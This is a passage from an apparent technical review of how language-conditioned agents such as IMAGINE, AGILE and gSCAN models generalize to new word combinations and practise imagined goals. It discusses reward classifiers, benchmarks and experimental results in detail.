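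Scores differed widely among the goals behind the 0.64 average. These include the eight "flower" goals, and if those all scored zero, the other 56 would average 0.73. In a separate test of only "grasp" goals, Karch and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.94 on 11 held-out sentences made of familiar words, such as "grasp red tree" and "grasp any fly". The weaker scores are therefore probably concentrated in the "flower" and "grow" goals. Results also varied a lot between training runs (± 0.22), so one agent might have a much better test for its imagined goals than another with the same design.

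Colas and colleagues judged that the whole-scene function's score of 0.60 on training goals was too low to support policy learning. The object-by-object function's average on held-out goals is only slightly higher, at 0.64. It may still support practice on some of those goals, because a function with that average could be reliable on many individual goals.

### Why scoring objects separately helps

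A function that scores objects separately has to learn what a held red tree looks like only once. The whole-scene function has different inputs for each position in the list of objects, so it must learn this separately for the first, second and third object. Colas and colleagues also gave the whole-scene function an attention vector, though one covering the whole scene, so the large gap in F1 is hard to attribute to attention alone.

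A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to decide whether a sentence was true of a whole episode in an extended version of Playground. The sentences could refer to the past or to an object's position, as in "grasp thing bottom of cat". They randomly held out 15% of the sentences from training. The best networks scored an F1 of 1.0 on held-out sentences about grasping objects identified by name or colour. They scored 0.96 on sentences with either spatial relations or time, such as those with "grow", and 0.89 on sentences that combined the two.

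Networks that merged all the objects at each moment into one summary did much worse, scoring 0.75 on the combined sentences. Merging the words of the sentence into one summary made little difference. So compressing a sentence into 100 numbers is probably not IMAGINE's main weakness, at least with sentences this short.

These scores are higher than IMAGINE's 0.64, but the test was easier in one important respect. Removing sentences at random still leaves many training sentences that combine "grow" with a plant, whereas IMAGINE receives no "grow" sentences that name a plant. Engineers also give both systems a list of objects described by the same set of properties, and much of the ability to generalize from a red cat to a red tree comes from that format.

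Newer success tests work from video and don't need such a list, but false positives are still a problem. *RoboReward* tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that handles images and text.

In *RoboReward* (2026), the model gave full marks to a robot that failed to pull a drawer out, and two out of five to a robot that succeeded in another example. *VLAW* (2026) found that a similar model judged too many failures to be successes when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an episode only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 removed many of these false positives, though a stricter threshold usually misses more real successes. Unfamiliar settings also remain difficult. *RoboJev* (2026), a model trained to detect success, reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on held-out data from the robot arm it was tested on,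 but in one unfamiliar setting the model it started from was slightly better at ranking outcomes.

### AGILE: learning success from examples

*Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE, the closest test before IMAGINE, for agents that follow instructions. An AGILE agent doesn't choose its own goals, but like an IMAGINE agent, it gets its reward from a learned classifier, which the paper calls a reward model. The agent moves coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid. Its instructions are formal expressions with meanings such as "put a red circle north of a blue square".

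The reward model's positive examples pair an instruction with a picture of the grid after someone has carried it out. Its negative examples come from the agent's own attempts, most of which are assumed to fail. As the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, and the reward model starts to learn to label successes as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the attempts by the reward model's score and discard the highest-scoring ones. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives worked best. When they kept a larger share, training started faster but later deteriorated.

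The examples also determine what the words mean. "North of" could mean anywhere higher up the grid, but Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that it meant the cell immediately above. The reward model learned this from the pictures well enough for the agent to succeed in 99.5% of episodes, though the best results required more than 100,000 examples. With 8,000, the success rate was about 60%.

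AGILE's test of new sentences kept 10% of the 990 possible instructions out of training, and the agent performed as well on these as on the rest. This result can't be compared directly with IMAGINE's 0.64, because it is an agent's success rate and IMAGINE's figure is a classifier's F1. AGILE's test was also easier, because the remaining 891 instructions still covered most combinations of words and the standard version of the network had a structure that followed the grammar of each instruction.

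Over the first 20 million training steps, the reward model's false positive rate was 20–50%, depending on the share of attempts it used as negatives, while its false negative rate stayed below 3%. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the false positives may have helped, because the agent got some reward for near misses before it could fully succeed. Consistent with this, AGILE learned faster than a standard algorithm that received the true reward. The high false positive rate was temporary, because wrongly rewarded attempts could go back into training as negative examples. IMAGINE has no such correction for its imagined goals, so a false positive that helps at first could keep rewarding the wrong outcome.

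In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a circle or a line. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no success test for this task and instead judged 200 final arrangements by eye. The agent had made the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% of the time with eight, half of them in another colour. The extra blocks got in its way, so the low score probably reflects trouble carrying out the instruction more than trouble understanding it. Human judgement is closer to intended meaning than a programmed rule is, but the experiment used instructions from training, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with the reward model about new ones.

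### Recognising success and achieving it

Bahdanau and colleagues argue that knowledge of what an instruction requires should generalize better than knowledge of how to carry it out. If so, an agent could use its success test to teach itself goals it can't yet achieve. A reviewer of the IMAGINE paper by Colas and colleagues offered the same explanation for why imagining goals helps.

To test the idea, Bahdanau and colleagues trained an AGILE agent as usual and then made all red squares immovable. The instructions meant the same as before and nearly all were still possible, but some now had to be carried out differently, such as by bringing the other block to the red square. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the agent's success rate fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the agent further with rewards from the old reward model, without updating that model, and the success rate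 rose to 69.3%.

The reward model was therefore still useful after the policy had stopped working well. But the agent recovered only 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost. The remaining 29 points could be due to errors in the reward model, too little practice, or tasks that had become harder. More importantly for imagined goals, the experiment kept the sentences the same. It shows that a success test can still work after the physics changes, but not that it works for a new sentence.

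The evidence is less favourable for new sentences. Karch and colleagues (2020) trained IMAGINE's goal-achievement function and policy together and compared them on held-out goals. The function seemed to generalize worse than the policy, especially on new colour–object pairs and on "grasp" with "fly". They caution that they computed the function's score on episodes from a different agent, so it may not reflect the feedback the learning agent received. The function was also scored by F1 and the policy by success rate, so a lower number for the function doesn't prove that it generalized worse.

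Still, the policy might do well on these goals, because grasping a red tree takes the same movements as grasping any other object and the policy only has to move to the right one. Growing a plant has the same sign of success as growing an animal but requires a different method. The advantage that Bahdanau and colleagues describe is therefore most plausible when a new goal calls for new behaviour, which is also when an agent most needs a reliable test of its own.

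## When trained systems interpret new word combinations correctly

IMAGINE judged some new sentences much more accurately than others, but Colas and colleagues used a single set of held-out goals, so their results can't show which conditions made the difference. Other researchers have varied those conditions one at a time. Most of their systems follow instructions and learn from outside rewards or demonstrations, but they too must handle word combinations that never occurred in training.

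### Same words, different combinations

A network can fail on a new sentence because a word is unfamiliar or because familiar words appear in a new combination. A fair test has to separate these causes. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) calls the basic elements of a dataset atoms and their combinations compounds. In a good test, every atom also occurs in training, at about the same frequency, while the compounds differ as much as possible from those in training. For example, a system might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

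They measure the difference in compounds with a number called compound divergence:

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is compound k's share of all compounds in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. A compound fifty times rarer in training than in the test set still adds about two thirds as much overlap as it would if it were equally common in both. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5, so an atom with the same imbalance would add only 14% as much.

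Keysers and colleagues generated 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, and trained three kinds of network to translate them into database queries. When they split the questions into training and test sets at random, every network scored above 97%. They then kept the number of training questions the same but maximised compound divergence, a measure of how differently the two sets combine the same elements. The best network averaged 18.9%. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11–22% for differences in sentence length.

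Apart from the "flower" goals, Playground's held-out goals follow the same idea, but their word frequencies differ from those of the other goals. "Grow" appears in about three quarters of the held-out goals and a quarter of the others, so a low score on the held-out goals could partly reflect a weak grasp of "grow" in general.

### Lifting, putting and negating

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D room. The agent receives first-person images and an instruction, and chooses among 26 actions. Its network is a standard design with no built-in grammar. In the basic task, the room contains two objects, and the agent earns a reward only if it carries out the instruction on the right one. To "find" an object, the agent must come within two metres and keep looking at it without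 picking it up, and to "lift" one, it must hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds.

Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find every object but to lift only some of them. When they then told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. It did equally well when it had learned lifting only from instructions that gave a colour, such as "lift a green object", and was then told to lift objects by name.

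Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with "put". The agent learned to lift every object in a set of small objects, but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place over 90% of the time. Each placement takes about 50 actions, including steering the object around the head of the bed. But, as the researchers point out, the movements are nearly the same for every object. The result is therefore closer to IMAGINE's "grasp any fly" than to "grow any plant", which requires a different method.

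Negation was much harder. For "find a not box", the agent had to go to whichever object wasn't the box. It learned "find" with every noun but "not" with only some, and the test used "not" with the rest:

| Nouns negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other nouns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Guessing would give 0.50, so after training with six nouns the agent went to the forbidden object more often than not. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a list of the other five training objects, rather than as anything except a box. Such a list doesn't help when neither object in the room is on it, which would explain a score near chance. The score probably fell below chance because the agent's other training had often rewarded it for going to a toothbrush when the instruction contained "toothbrush", and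 never for avoiding one. With 100 nouns, a list is harder to memorise and a general rule fits the training data more simply.

The surroundings also affected how well agents handled new combinations. Hill and colleagues built a version of the "put" task with only ten objects, three of which the agent put on the bed during training. With the other seven, it succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room but only 40% in a flat grid seen from above. When they changed the grid so that the view moved with the agent, success rose to 60%. They suggest that an agent can more easily reuse what it has learned when it always appears in the same place in the image. In another comparison, a network that judged still pictures identified 80% of new colour–shape combinations, while an agent that could move around and look from different angles identified all of them.

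IMAGINE receives a list of object properties instead of images, so it wouldn't gain from varied views in the same way. The negation result is more relevant to IMAGINE because it shows that an agent can follow every training instruction and still have learned the wrong meaning.

### gSCAN: finding the object and moving correctly

SCAN, the set of commands described earlier, has no world in which to carry them out. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) added one and called the result gSCAN. Each command, such as "walk to the small red circle", comes with a grid of coloured shapes, and the network must output the exact sequence of actions. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations. Most of the tests share one training set, from which particular combinations were removed. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*,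 Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried a transformer, the general-purpose design behind today's language models.

| What is missing from training | 2020 network | 2021 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division) | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| A red square as the target | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| "Push" with a square of size 3 | 92.5% | 100.0% |
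| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", except in one example | 0% | 0% |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 22.7% | 22.2% |

The "push" test is the one most like growing a plant. Large objects are heavy, so the agent has to push or pull them twice to move them one grid cell. The network had never pushed a square of size 3, but it had pulled squares of that size thousands of times and had pushed other shapes of that size. Even the 2020 network combined these facts correctly.

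The transformer succeeded largely because its processing of the command and of the grid could influence each other. Without that exchange, its score on yellow squares fell from 99.9% to 31.4%. But the exchange hurt performance in a new test by Qiu and colleagues, which used commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle". When training left out "north of", the full transformer scored 59.3% and the version without the exchange scored 86.3%. So a design that handles one kind of new combination well may handle another badly.

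In the tests the transformer failed, finding the target was seldom the main difficulty. It ended in the right square 98% of the time with "cautiously" and 88% of the time with "pull" and "while spinning", but it didn't move in the right manner. When the target was to the south-west, it usually reached the correct row or column, but never both. The tests it passed mostly depend on working out which object a phrase refers to.

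The transformer's successes are encouraging for goal-achievement functions, which also have to work out which object a phrase refers to and don't have to produce any actions. But on most tests, the transformer needed a lot of data to handle commands that use only a handful of words. Its accuracy dropped sharply once Qiu and colleagues removed more than about 60% of its 360,000 training examples.

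### When the meanings of the parts add up

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) offers a mathematical account of such successes and failures. It studies kernel models, whose output for a new case depends on how similar that case is to the training cases. These models are simpler than neural networks but approximate them under certain conditions. The theory assumes that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

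They prove that such a model's output for a new case is always the sum of one value for each component and one for each combination of its components that occurred together in training. With two components, the output for a training case is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, where f₁₂ is specific to that pair. A new pair has no f₁₂, so the output is f₁ + f₂.

This can go wrong even if the task is addition itself. Suppose a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4, but trains only on pairs that contain a zero. It learns 3 + 0 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 perfectly, and then has to add 3 and 4:

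| Pair | Value for the first number | Value for the second number | Value for the exact pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 (training) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 4 (training) | 0 | 2⅔ | 1⅓ | 4 |
| 3 and 4 (new) | 2 | 2⅔ | none | 4⅔ |

The model gives 4⅔ instead of 7 because it stored a third of each training answer under the exact pair. Gradient descent, the usual training method, causes this because it favours many small weights over a few large ones, so it spreads the answer over every value available. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the effect a memorization leak. In this kind of task, it multiplies every new answer by the same factor:

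m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the model represents single components compared with exact pairs, and is 0.4 in the example. p is the number of values that occur in training with every partner. Only zero does here, so p is 1 and m is ⅔. If training included every pair containing −1, 0 or 1, p would be 3 and the model's answer would be 6. More varied training therefore shrinks the error, but it disappears only if the model doesn't represent exact pairs at all (S = ½). Deep networks that added handwritten digits made the same kind of error, which shrank as the training set included more combinations.

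IMAGINE's function returns a yes or no, so a leak would matter only if it pushed the estimated probability across 0.5. The function could then miss a real success on an imagined goal while still scoring well on known goals.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also describe a shortcut bias. In their example, a context signal tells the model which of two features to report, and each feature belongs to category 1 or 2. If training leaves out every case where the first feature is in category 2 and the second in category 1, three combinations remain:

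| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context A (report the first) | Answer in context B (report the second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that always answers 1 in context A and 2 in context B is right in two thirds of the training cases and can memorise the rest, but it is always wrong in the cases left out of training. Deep networks trained on images learned this shortcut and scored below chance on the left-out cases. IMAGINE could learn a similar shortcut for "grow". Whenever a "grow" sentence in training names a kind of object, it is an animal or a category that covers animals, so a function that treated "grow" as "an animal got bigger" would make few errors on known goals.

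The theory also suggests why "not" is harder to extend than "grow". For "grow any plant", an additive model can add a value for pairing "grow" with something that got bigger to a value for pairing "plant" with a rose. It judges correctly if only the sum of both values passes the threshold. For "not toothbrush", the model has learned from "find a toothbrush" to give a high value to pairing the word "toothbrush" with a toothbrush. That value should now count against the object, but adding a separate value for "not" can't reverse it. An additive model would therefore tend to choose the toothbrush, as the agent with six negated nouns did.

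This reasoning doesn't explain why accuracy rose to 0.78 with 100 nouns. The theory assumes the model's measure of similarity stays fixed, but a deep network can change its internal representations as it learns.

### Which combinations a robot needs to practise

Robot researchers have a practical reason to study new word combinations, because demonstrations are expensive and the number of possible instructions grows quickly. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated robot arm to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers, and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

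Wang and colleagues trained a robot on 16 of 64 tasks, each combining an object, a container and a button. They chose the 16 so that every pair of items of different types appeared together once. The robot then succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the 48 unseen tasks. When trained on all 64 tasks, its overall success rate was 78.6%. When trained on only four tasks, which together used each item once, it almost always failed on the other 60.

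They also took a robot trained on four tasks and gave it one demonstration of each of the 64. Its success rate on the 60 additional tasks rose from 0.4%, when they were unseen, to 54.7% after the demonstrations. A robot trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did far worse. The first robot apparently had most of the skills already and needed to learn which ones an unfamiliar instruction called for.

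The 78.2% applies to tasks that were less novel than IMAGINE's. Each unseen task was a new set of three parts, but the robot had practised every pair within it. In Playground, "grow" and "plant" never occur together. The parts of the robot's instruction were also independent, so the choice of button didn't affect how to place the object. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, and the instruction named only the second container. The right place for the first object therefore depended on a later part of the instruction. The robot made fewer mistakes when training covered more pairings of the first object with the second container.

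### Large models that ignore the instruction

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which combine a pretrained model of images and text with a network that outputs movements. The pretraining does not guarantee that these models handle new combinations correctly. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in familiar scenes with an instruction that named a different object from the one the robot had learned to handle there. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in 0% of attempts, and the newer π0.5 in 0–1%.

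Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. Each demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction, and the scene alone is often enough to predict what the robot should do. The model can therefore learn to ignore the words, much as Lippl and Stachenfeld's models relied on context. In Hill's experiments, each room held a right and a wrong object, so the agent couldn't reliably earn rewards without using the instruction.

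To fix this, they train the movement network on images alone before adding language, so that it doesn't have to learn how to move and how to use words from the same unbalanced data. The best version raised success to between 12% and 62%, depending on the set of tasks. On a real robot, their model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5.

A model can also work out the right task and still act wrongly. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) reworded instructions for tasks that robots already knew. The success rate of one model, VLA-Adapter, fell from 98.2% to 46.8%. In a smaller experiment, they gave it a reworded instruction but replaced one internal signal with the signal produced by the original wording, and success rose from 60% to 96%. Its movements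 with a reworded instruction were also usually closest to those for the correct task, so the meaning had largely survived. New combinations may cause errors that these new wordings of old tasks did not, but the results show that a robot's failure to carry out an instruction doesn't prove that its model misinterpreted it.

### Several conditions at once

Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, gave language models a list of objects from a real robot's surroundings and an instruction with two or three constraints, such as "Choose exactly 1 object: object_4; exclude object_2 and never inspect object_3." The models only had to name the right choice, and no robot carried it out. Liu and colleagues also tested each constraint separately to measure how often a model that handled each one alone also handled them together.

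| Model | Accuracy on combined constraints | Success when every single constraint was solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 100.0% |

Three of the four models sometimes failed on a combination even though they could solve all its parts. Each model's figure in the right-hand column covers only the cases where it had solved the parts, so the column doesn't rank the models. Qwen2.5 has a perfect score there but the lowest overall accuracy. The column also seems to count groups of four related instructions, which would explain why GLM-5 scores lower there than on single instructions. Still, the failures are notable because the instructions are so simple. The example above names the correct object outright.

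### Rewarding the whole answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to copy correct answers piece by piece, while reinforcement learning rewards it for complete answers that are correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models from 2024. On the questions of Keysers and colleagues, divided for maximum compound divergence, Llama scored 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 18.9% for the best network of 2019. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Llama had already trained on a vast amount of other text, and the combinations may not have been new to it.

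Reinforcement learning after initial supervised training added about two points to Llama's score. It helped more on SCAN's length test, where the score rose from 11.9% to 18.5% with a simple right-or-wrong reward and to 23.4% with partial credit for correct pieces and structure. Supervised models were more likely to produce sequences that were common in training, even when these didn't fit the question.

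The gains nearly disappeared when each model could make ten attempts. On the length test, at least one attempt was correct for 23.8% of commands after supervised training, and for 23.8% or 24.4% after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. It also relied on a reward computed from the known correct answer.

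### What an agent can arrange for itself

In all these studies, the systems did better when familiar words had appeared in many different combinations. An agent that recombines its own goals always uses familiar words, and by doing more varied things it can prompt its partner to combine them in more ways. It could also check whether every pair of words in an imagined goal has occurred together before, and trust its interpretation more if so. That check might work well for long goals like those of Wang and colleagues, but in Playground no achievable goal that IMAGINE imagines would pass, since each contains a pair the partner never uses.

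The words must also make a difference during training, and most words in Playground do. "Grow" is the main exception, and the agent can't correct that alone because it depends on the partner's descriptions.

Even systems that handle nouns and colours well have trouble with words such as "not" and "cautiously". IMAGINE avoids the problem because its vocabulary has no such words. An agent that learned from ordinary speech would soon encounter them, and if it created goals by swapping words by position, many of its new goals would contain them.

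The agent can't supply the right answer itself. Hill's agent got its rewards from the simulator, gSCAN's networks copied correct demonstrations, and Fu and Liu compared each output with a reference. For an imagined goal, however, IMAGINE has only its own interpretation of the sentence. The jump from 0.4% to 54.7% in the robot experiment suggests that a single outside example per goal could help a lot, but a goal that the partner has described is no longer imagined.

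## What practising imagined goals does to skill and exploration

IMAGINE begins training with no goals at all. In its first episodes it feeds its policy random numbers in place of an encoded sentence, and it carries on like this until the partner has described something. Colas and colleagues switched imagination on after 6,000 episodes in some runs and after 48,000, about halfway through training, in others. In a third group of runs they left it off. Once imagination is on, training repeats five steps:

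1. The agent draws a target goal, half the time from the known goals and half the time from the imagined ones.
2. The partner arranges the scene for that target, and the agent acts.
3. The agent stores each step of the episode. The partner describes the final scene, and any new description becomes a known goal.
4. The agent takes a batch of stored steps from past episodes, pairs them with known or imagined goals, and uses its goal-achievement function to compute the reward for each pair. It chooses the pairs so that half of them earn a reward.
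5. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that earn more of this reward.

The partner never mentions an imagined goal in its descriptions, so any skill the agent gains by practising one comes from its own judgements of whether it succeeded. Colas and colleagues call this improvement behavioural adaptation.

### From food to water

Colas and colleagues' main example is growing plants. By the time the agent starts imagining goals, it has learned from its partner's descriptions to grow animals, which grow with either food or water. They tested the policy on plant goals at that point, before it had practised any (a zero-shot test). The agent brought the plant food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. This was a reasonable guess, but it can succeed only half the time, because plants grow only with water.

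The agent then starts to imagine and practise goals such as "grow any plant". If its goal-achievement function has extended "grow" correctly, the function returns 1 only when a plant has got bigger, so the agent is rewarded for bringing water but not food. Over further training the agent brought water more often, and its success on plant goals rose above one half. The function needs no information about water because it checks only the result.

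It's hard to tell how much trial and error this took, because Colas and colleagues don't report how often the agent could choose between food and water. The figure of one half assumes that it could. In training, however, the partner adds a plant and water to the scene for a plant goal. That leaves only one of the three objects to chance, so food would seldom be there, and an agent that brought whatever supply it found would usually succeed. It could still learn the difference from other episodes, such as one where the goal was to grow a lion and the scene happened to contain food and a rose.

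### The gain on held-out goals

To measure the overall effect, they tested each of the 64 held-out goals in 30 episodes and averaged the success rates, with ten training runs per condition. They did this for two designs of the policy:

| Policy | With imagination | Without imagination | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes each object separately | 0.76 ± 0.10 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| Takes in the whole scene at once | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.66 |

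Nearly all of the gain in the first row probably comes from the plant goals. An agent without imagination would average 34 out of 64, or 0.53, if it always achieved the 12 held-out goals that involve neither plants nor flowers in a new way (such as "grasp any fly"), achieved the 44 plant goals half the time, and always failed the eight "flower" goals. This is close to the measured 0.51. Under the same assumptions about the other goals, an average of 0.76 means the agent with imagination succeeds on plant goals about 83% of the time.

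The object-based policy resembles the goal-achievement function, but it adds up its results for the objects instead of combining them with a logical OR:

π(s, z) = A( P(s₁ ⊙ β) + P(s₂ ⊙ β) + P(s₃ ⊙ β) )

Here z is the encoded goal, s₁ to s₃ are the parts of the scene that concern each object, β is an attention vector computed from z, and A turns the sum into a movement. Because the network P is the same for every object, what the policy learns about an object applies wherever that object appears in the list. This is also true of the goal-achievement function, but not of a whole-scene policy.

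Both policies trained with goal-achievement functions of the same design, so a poorer source of rewards doesn't explain the second row. But the whole-scene policy mastered only 40% of the goals the partner described, compared with 95% for the object-based policy. It would rarely manage to grow a plant, so it would rarely earn the reward it could learn from.

Attention probably matters less than sharing a network across objects. When Colas and colleagues removed attention from the whole-scene policy and joined the encoded goal to the scene data, performance didn't change significantly. They didn't report the same test for the object-based policy.

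### Better and worse imagination

Colas and colleagues also tested how much the coverage and precision of the imagined goals matter by varying each. Coverage is the share of held-out goals that the agent imagined, and precision is the share of imagined goals that it could achieve. The precision figures below again come from counting sentences.

| Imagined goals | Coverage | Precision | Success on held-out goals |
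|---|---|---|---|
| Standard word swaps | 87.5% | 41% | Significantly better than no imagination |
| Half of them removed at random | 44% | 41% | Significantly better than no imagination |
| One random string of words added for each failed sentence | 87.5% | 26% | No significant difference from no imagination |
| Exactly the 64 held-out goals (the "oracle") | 100% | 100% | About the same as standard word swaps |
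| Random strings of words only | Near 0% | Near 0% | No significant difference from no imagination |

With half the goals removed, agents did about as well on plant goals they had never imagined as on those they had practised, and better on both than agents without imagination. Practice at growing a red rose seems to help with growing a blue cactus. This is encouraging for larger vocabularies, where no agent could imagine every goal.

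The random strings are a control to check whether imagined goals help just by adding variety, since adding noise to a network's training can sometimes improve its performance on new cases. Neither random strings nor random numbers in place of encoded goals brought a significant gain, so the content of the imagined goals matters.

The lower-precision result is harder to explain. If the agent draws evenly from its imagined goals, the share of its episodes spent on achievable imagined goals is 50% with the oracle, 21% with standard swaps and 13% with the added nonsense. The drop from 50% to 21% made little difference, so lost time alone probably does not explain why a further drop to 13% removed the gain.

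The added goals were also worse. A good goal-achievement function will never reward an attempt to grow a lamp, but it may reward arbitrary behaviour when the goal is a random string. Colas and colleagues didn't test these two explanations separately. A non-significant difference also doesn't rule out a small gain.

### Watering the furniture

To measure exploration, Colas and colleagues counted what they call interesting interactions, meaning behaviour that a person watching would take to be deliberate. They looked at the most recent 600 episodes and counted an interaction once for each episode in which it occurred, whether or not the agent was aiming for it. They kept separate counts for three sets of interactions:

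- **Described goals.** Agents with and without imagination scored about the same. With the added nonsense or with random strings alone, the count fell below that of agents without imagination, probably because the agent had less time for meaningful goals.
- **Held-out goals.** Imagination raised the count, and the oracle raised it most. Agents with half their imagined goals removed scored higher than those with the full set. Colas and colleagues suggest that having fewer goals let them practise each one more.
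- **Bringing food or water to furniture or to another supply.** This achieves nothing in Playground. Standard imagination raised the count, but the oracle didn't, because it never proposes goals such as "grow any lamp".

Colas and colleagues compare the third kind of behaviour to a child trying to feed a doll. They consider it worthwhile exploration because an agent that has grown lions can't know beforehand that lamps don't grow. But the rise in the count follows almost directly from the design. An agent that has learned to grow things by bringing them supplies will bring supplies to a lamp when it sets itself the goal of growing one. The count also doesn't fall when the agent could have learned from earlier failures and stopped trying.

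### A partner who is seldom there

In the standard set-up, the partner describes every episode completely, which would be tiring for a real person. Colas and colleagues therefore tried less demanding arrangements, with five training runs each, and compared them with agents that had a full-time partner but no imagination:

| Partner's descriptions | Success on held-out goals, compared with full descriptions and no imagination |
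|---|---|
| Complete, in a random 10% of episodes | About the same |
| Complete, in the first 10% of episodes only | Significantly better |
| One true and one false description per episode | About the same |
| One true and one false description, in half of episodes | About the same |

Imagination thus made up for much of the missing feedback. The early partner may have done best because the agent got a reliable goal-achievement function sooner and could use it for the rest of training. There were few runs, though, so results described as "about the same" could differ moderately.

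These runs reduced only the partner's descriptions. The partner also arranges the scene, and Colas and colleagues don't report any runs without this help. When the agent announces "grow red tree", the script adds a red tree and water. To do so, it must identify "tree" as an object, apply "red" to it, and classify a tree as a plant that needs water. The researchers describe the held-out goals as unknown to the partner, but this is true only of its descriptions.

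This help lets the agent practise much more often. If the script filled scenes at random, with every type and colour equally likely, only about 5% of scenes would contain both a plant and water, and only about 0.2% would contain both a red tree and water. An agent without a partner to set the scene would have to choose goals that suit its surroundings or look for what it needs. Colas and colleagues list the first option, making imagined goals depend on the initial scene, as future work.

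### What the reviewers questioned

In the public reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one of the four reviewers of the paper by Colas and colleagues asked how the partner sets the scene when an imagined goal is impossible. The published rules contain most of the answer, because the script responds to the words of the goal whether or not the agent can achieve it. But the rules specify which supply to add for animals and plants, not for furniture.

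Several reviewers of the paper by Colas and colleagues thought the test was too simple. They pointed out that Playground has only 256 achievable goals, and that its language is natural only in a technical sense because every sentence follows a template. Two brought up BabyAI, an established grid world for agents that follow instructions. One asked whether the method would work there, and the other suggested testing the learned skills on related tasks. The meta-reviewer also called the environment "quite simplistic", but found the results interesting enough to accept the paper.

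In the published version, Colas and colleagues defend the small set of goals as a way to control complexity and study generalization carefully. They also argue that Playground has features earlier environments lacked, such as categories of objects that respond differently to the same action. These are good reasons to start with Playground, but they don't show that the method would work elsewhere.

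The researchers expect word swaps to scale to more realistic language, noting that swaps worked well despite modest precision and that Andreas had used a similar method on more complex text. But only about half of the sentences that Andreas's method made from plain text had an acceptable meaning, and in Playground lower precision seemed to cancel the benefit. Richer language would probably require a way to discard bad goals.

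One reviewer asked when a person would be available to describe what an agent did but not to say whether it achieved its goal. Colas and colleagues answer that descriptions are easier to give when nobody knows beforehand what effects are possible, because people can't instruct an agent to do something they haven't thought of.

### Discarding bad goals by agreement

Colas and colleagues suggested two ways to choose among imagined goals but tested neither. In the first, the agent would compare several goal-achievement functions, as mentioned earlier, and discard any goal on which they often disagree.

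Checking whether the functions agree would help remove sentences such as "grasp blue red thing", but not "grow any lamp". If all the functions have learned "grow" and "lamp", they will give the same output, that no lamp has ever grown, and the goal will pass the test. The standard procedure produces few ill-formed sentences, so removing them would barely raise its precision. The test would be more useful for a method that produced a lot of nonsense.

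*Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) uses disagreement in the opposite way, to find goals worth practising. It trains several value functions, which estimate how much reward the agent will collect if it pursues a goal. The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of these estimates:

δ(g) = standard deviation of Q₁(g), …, Q_K(g)

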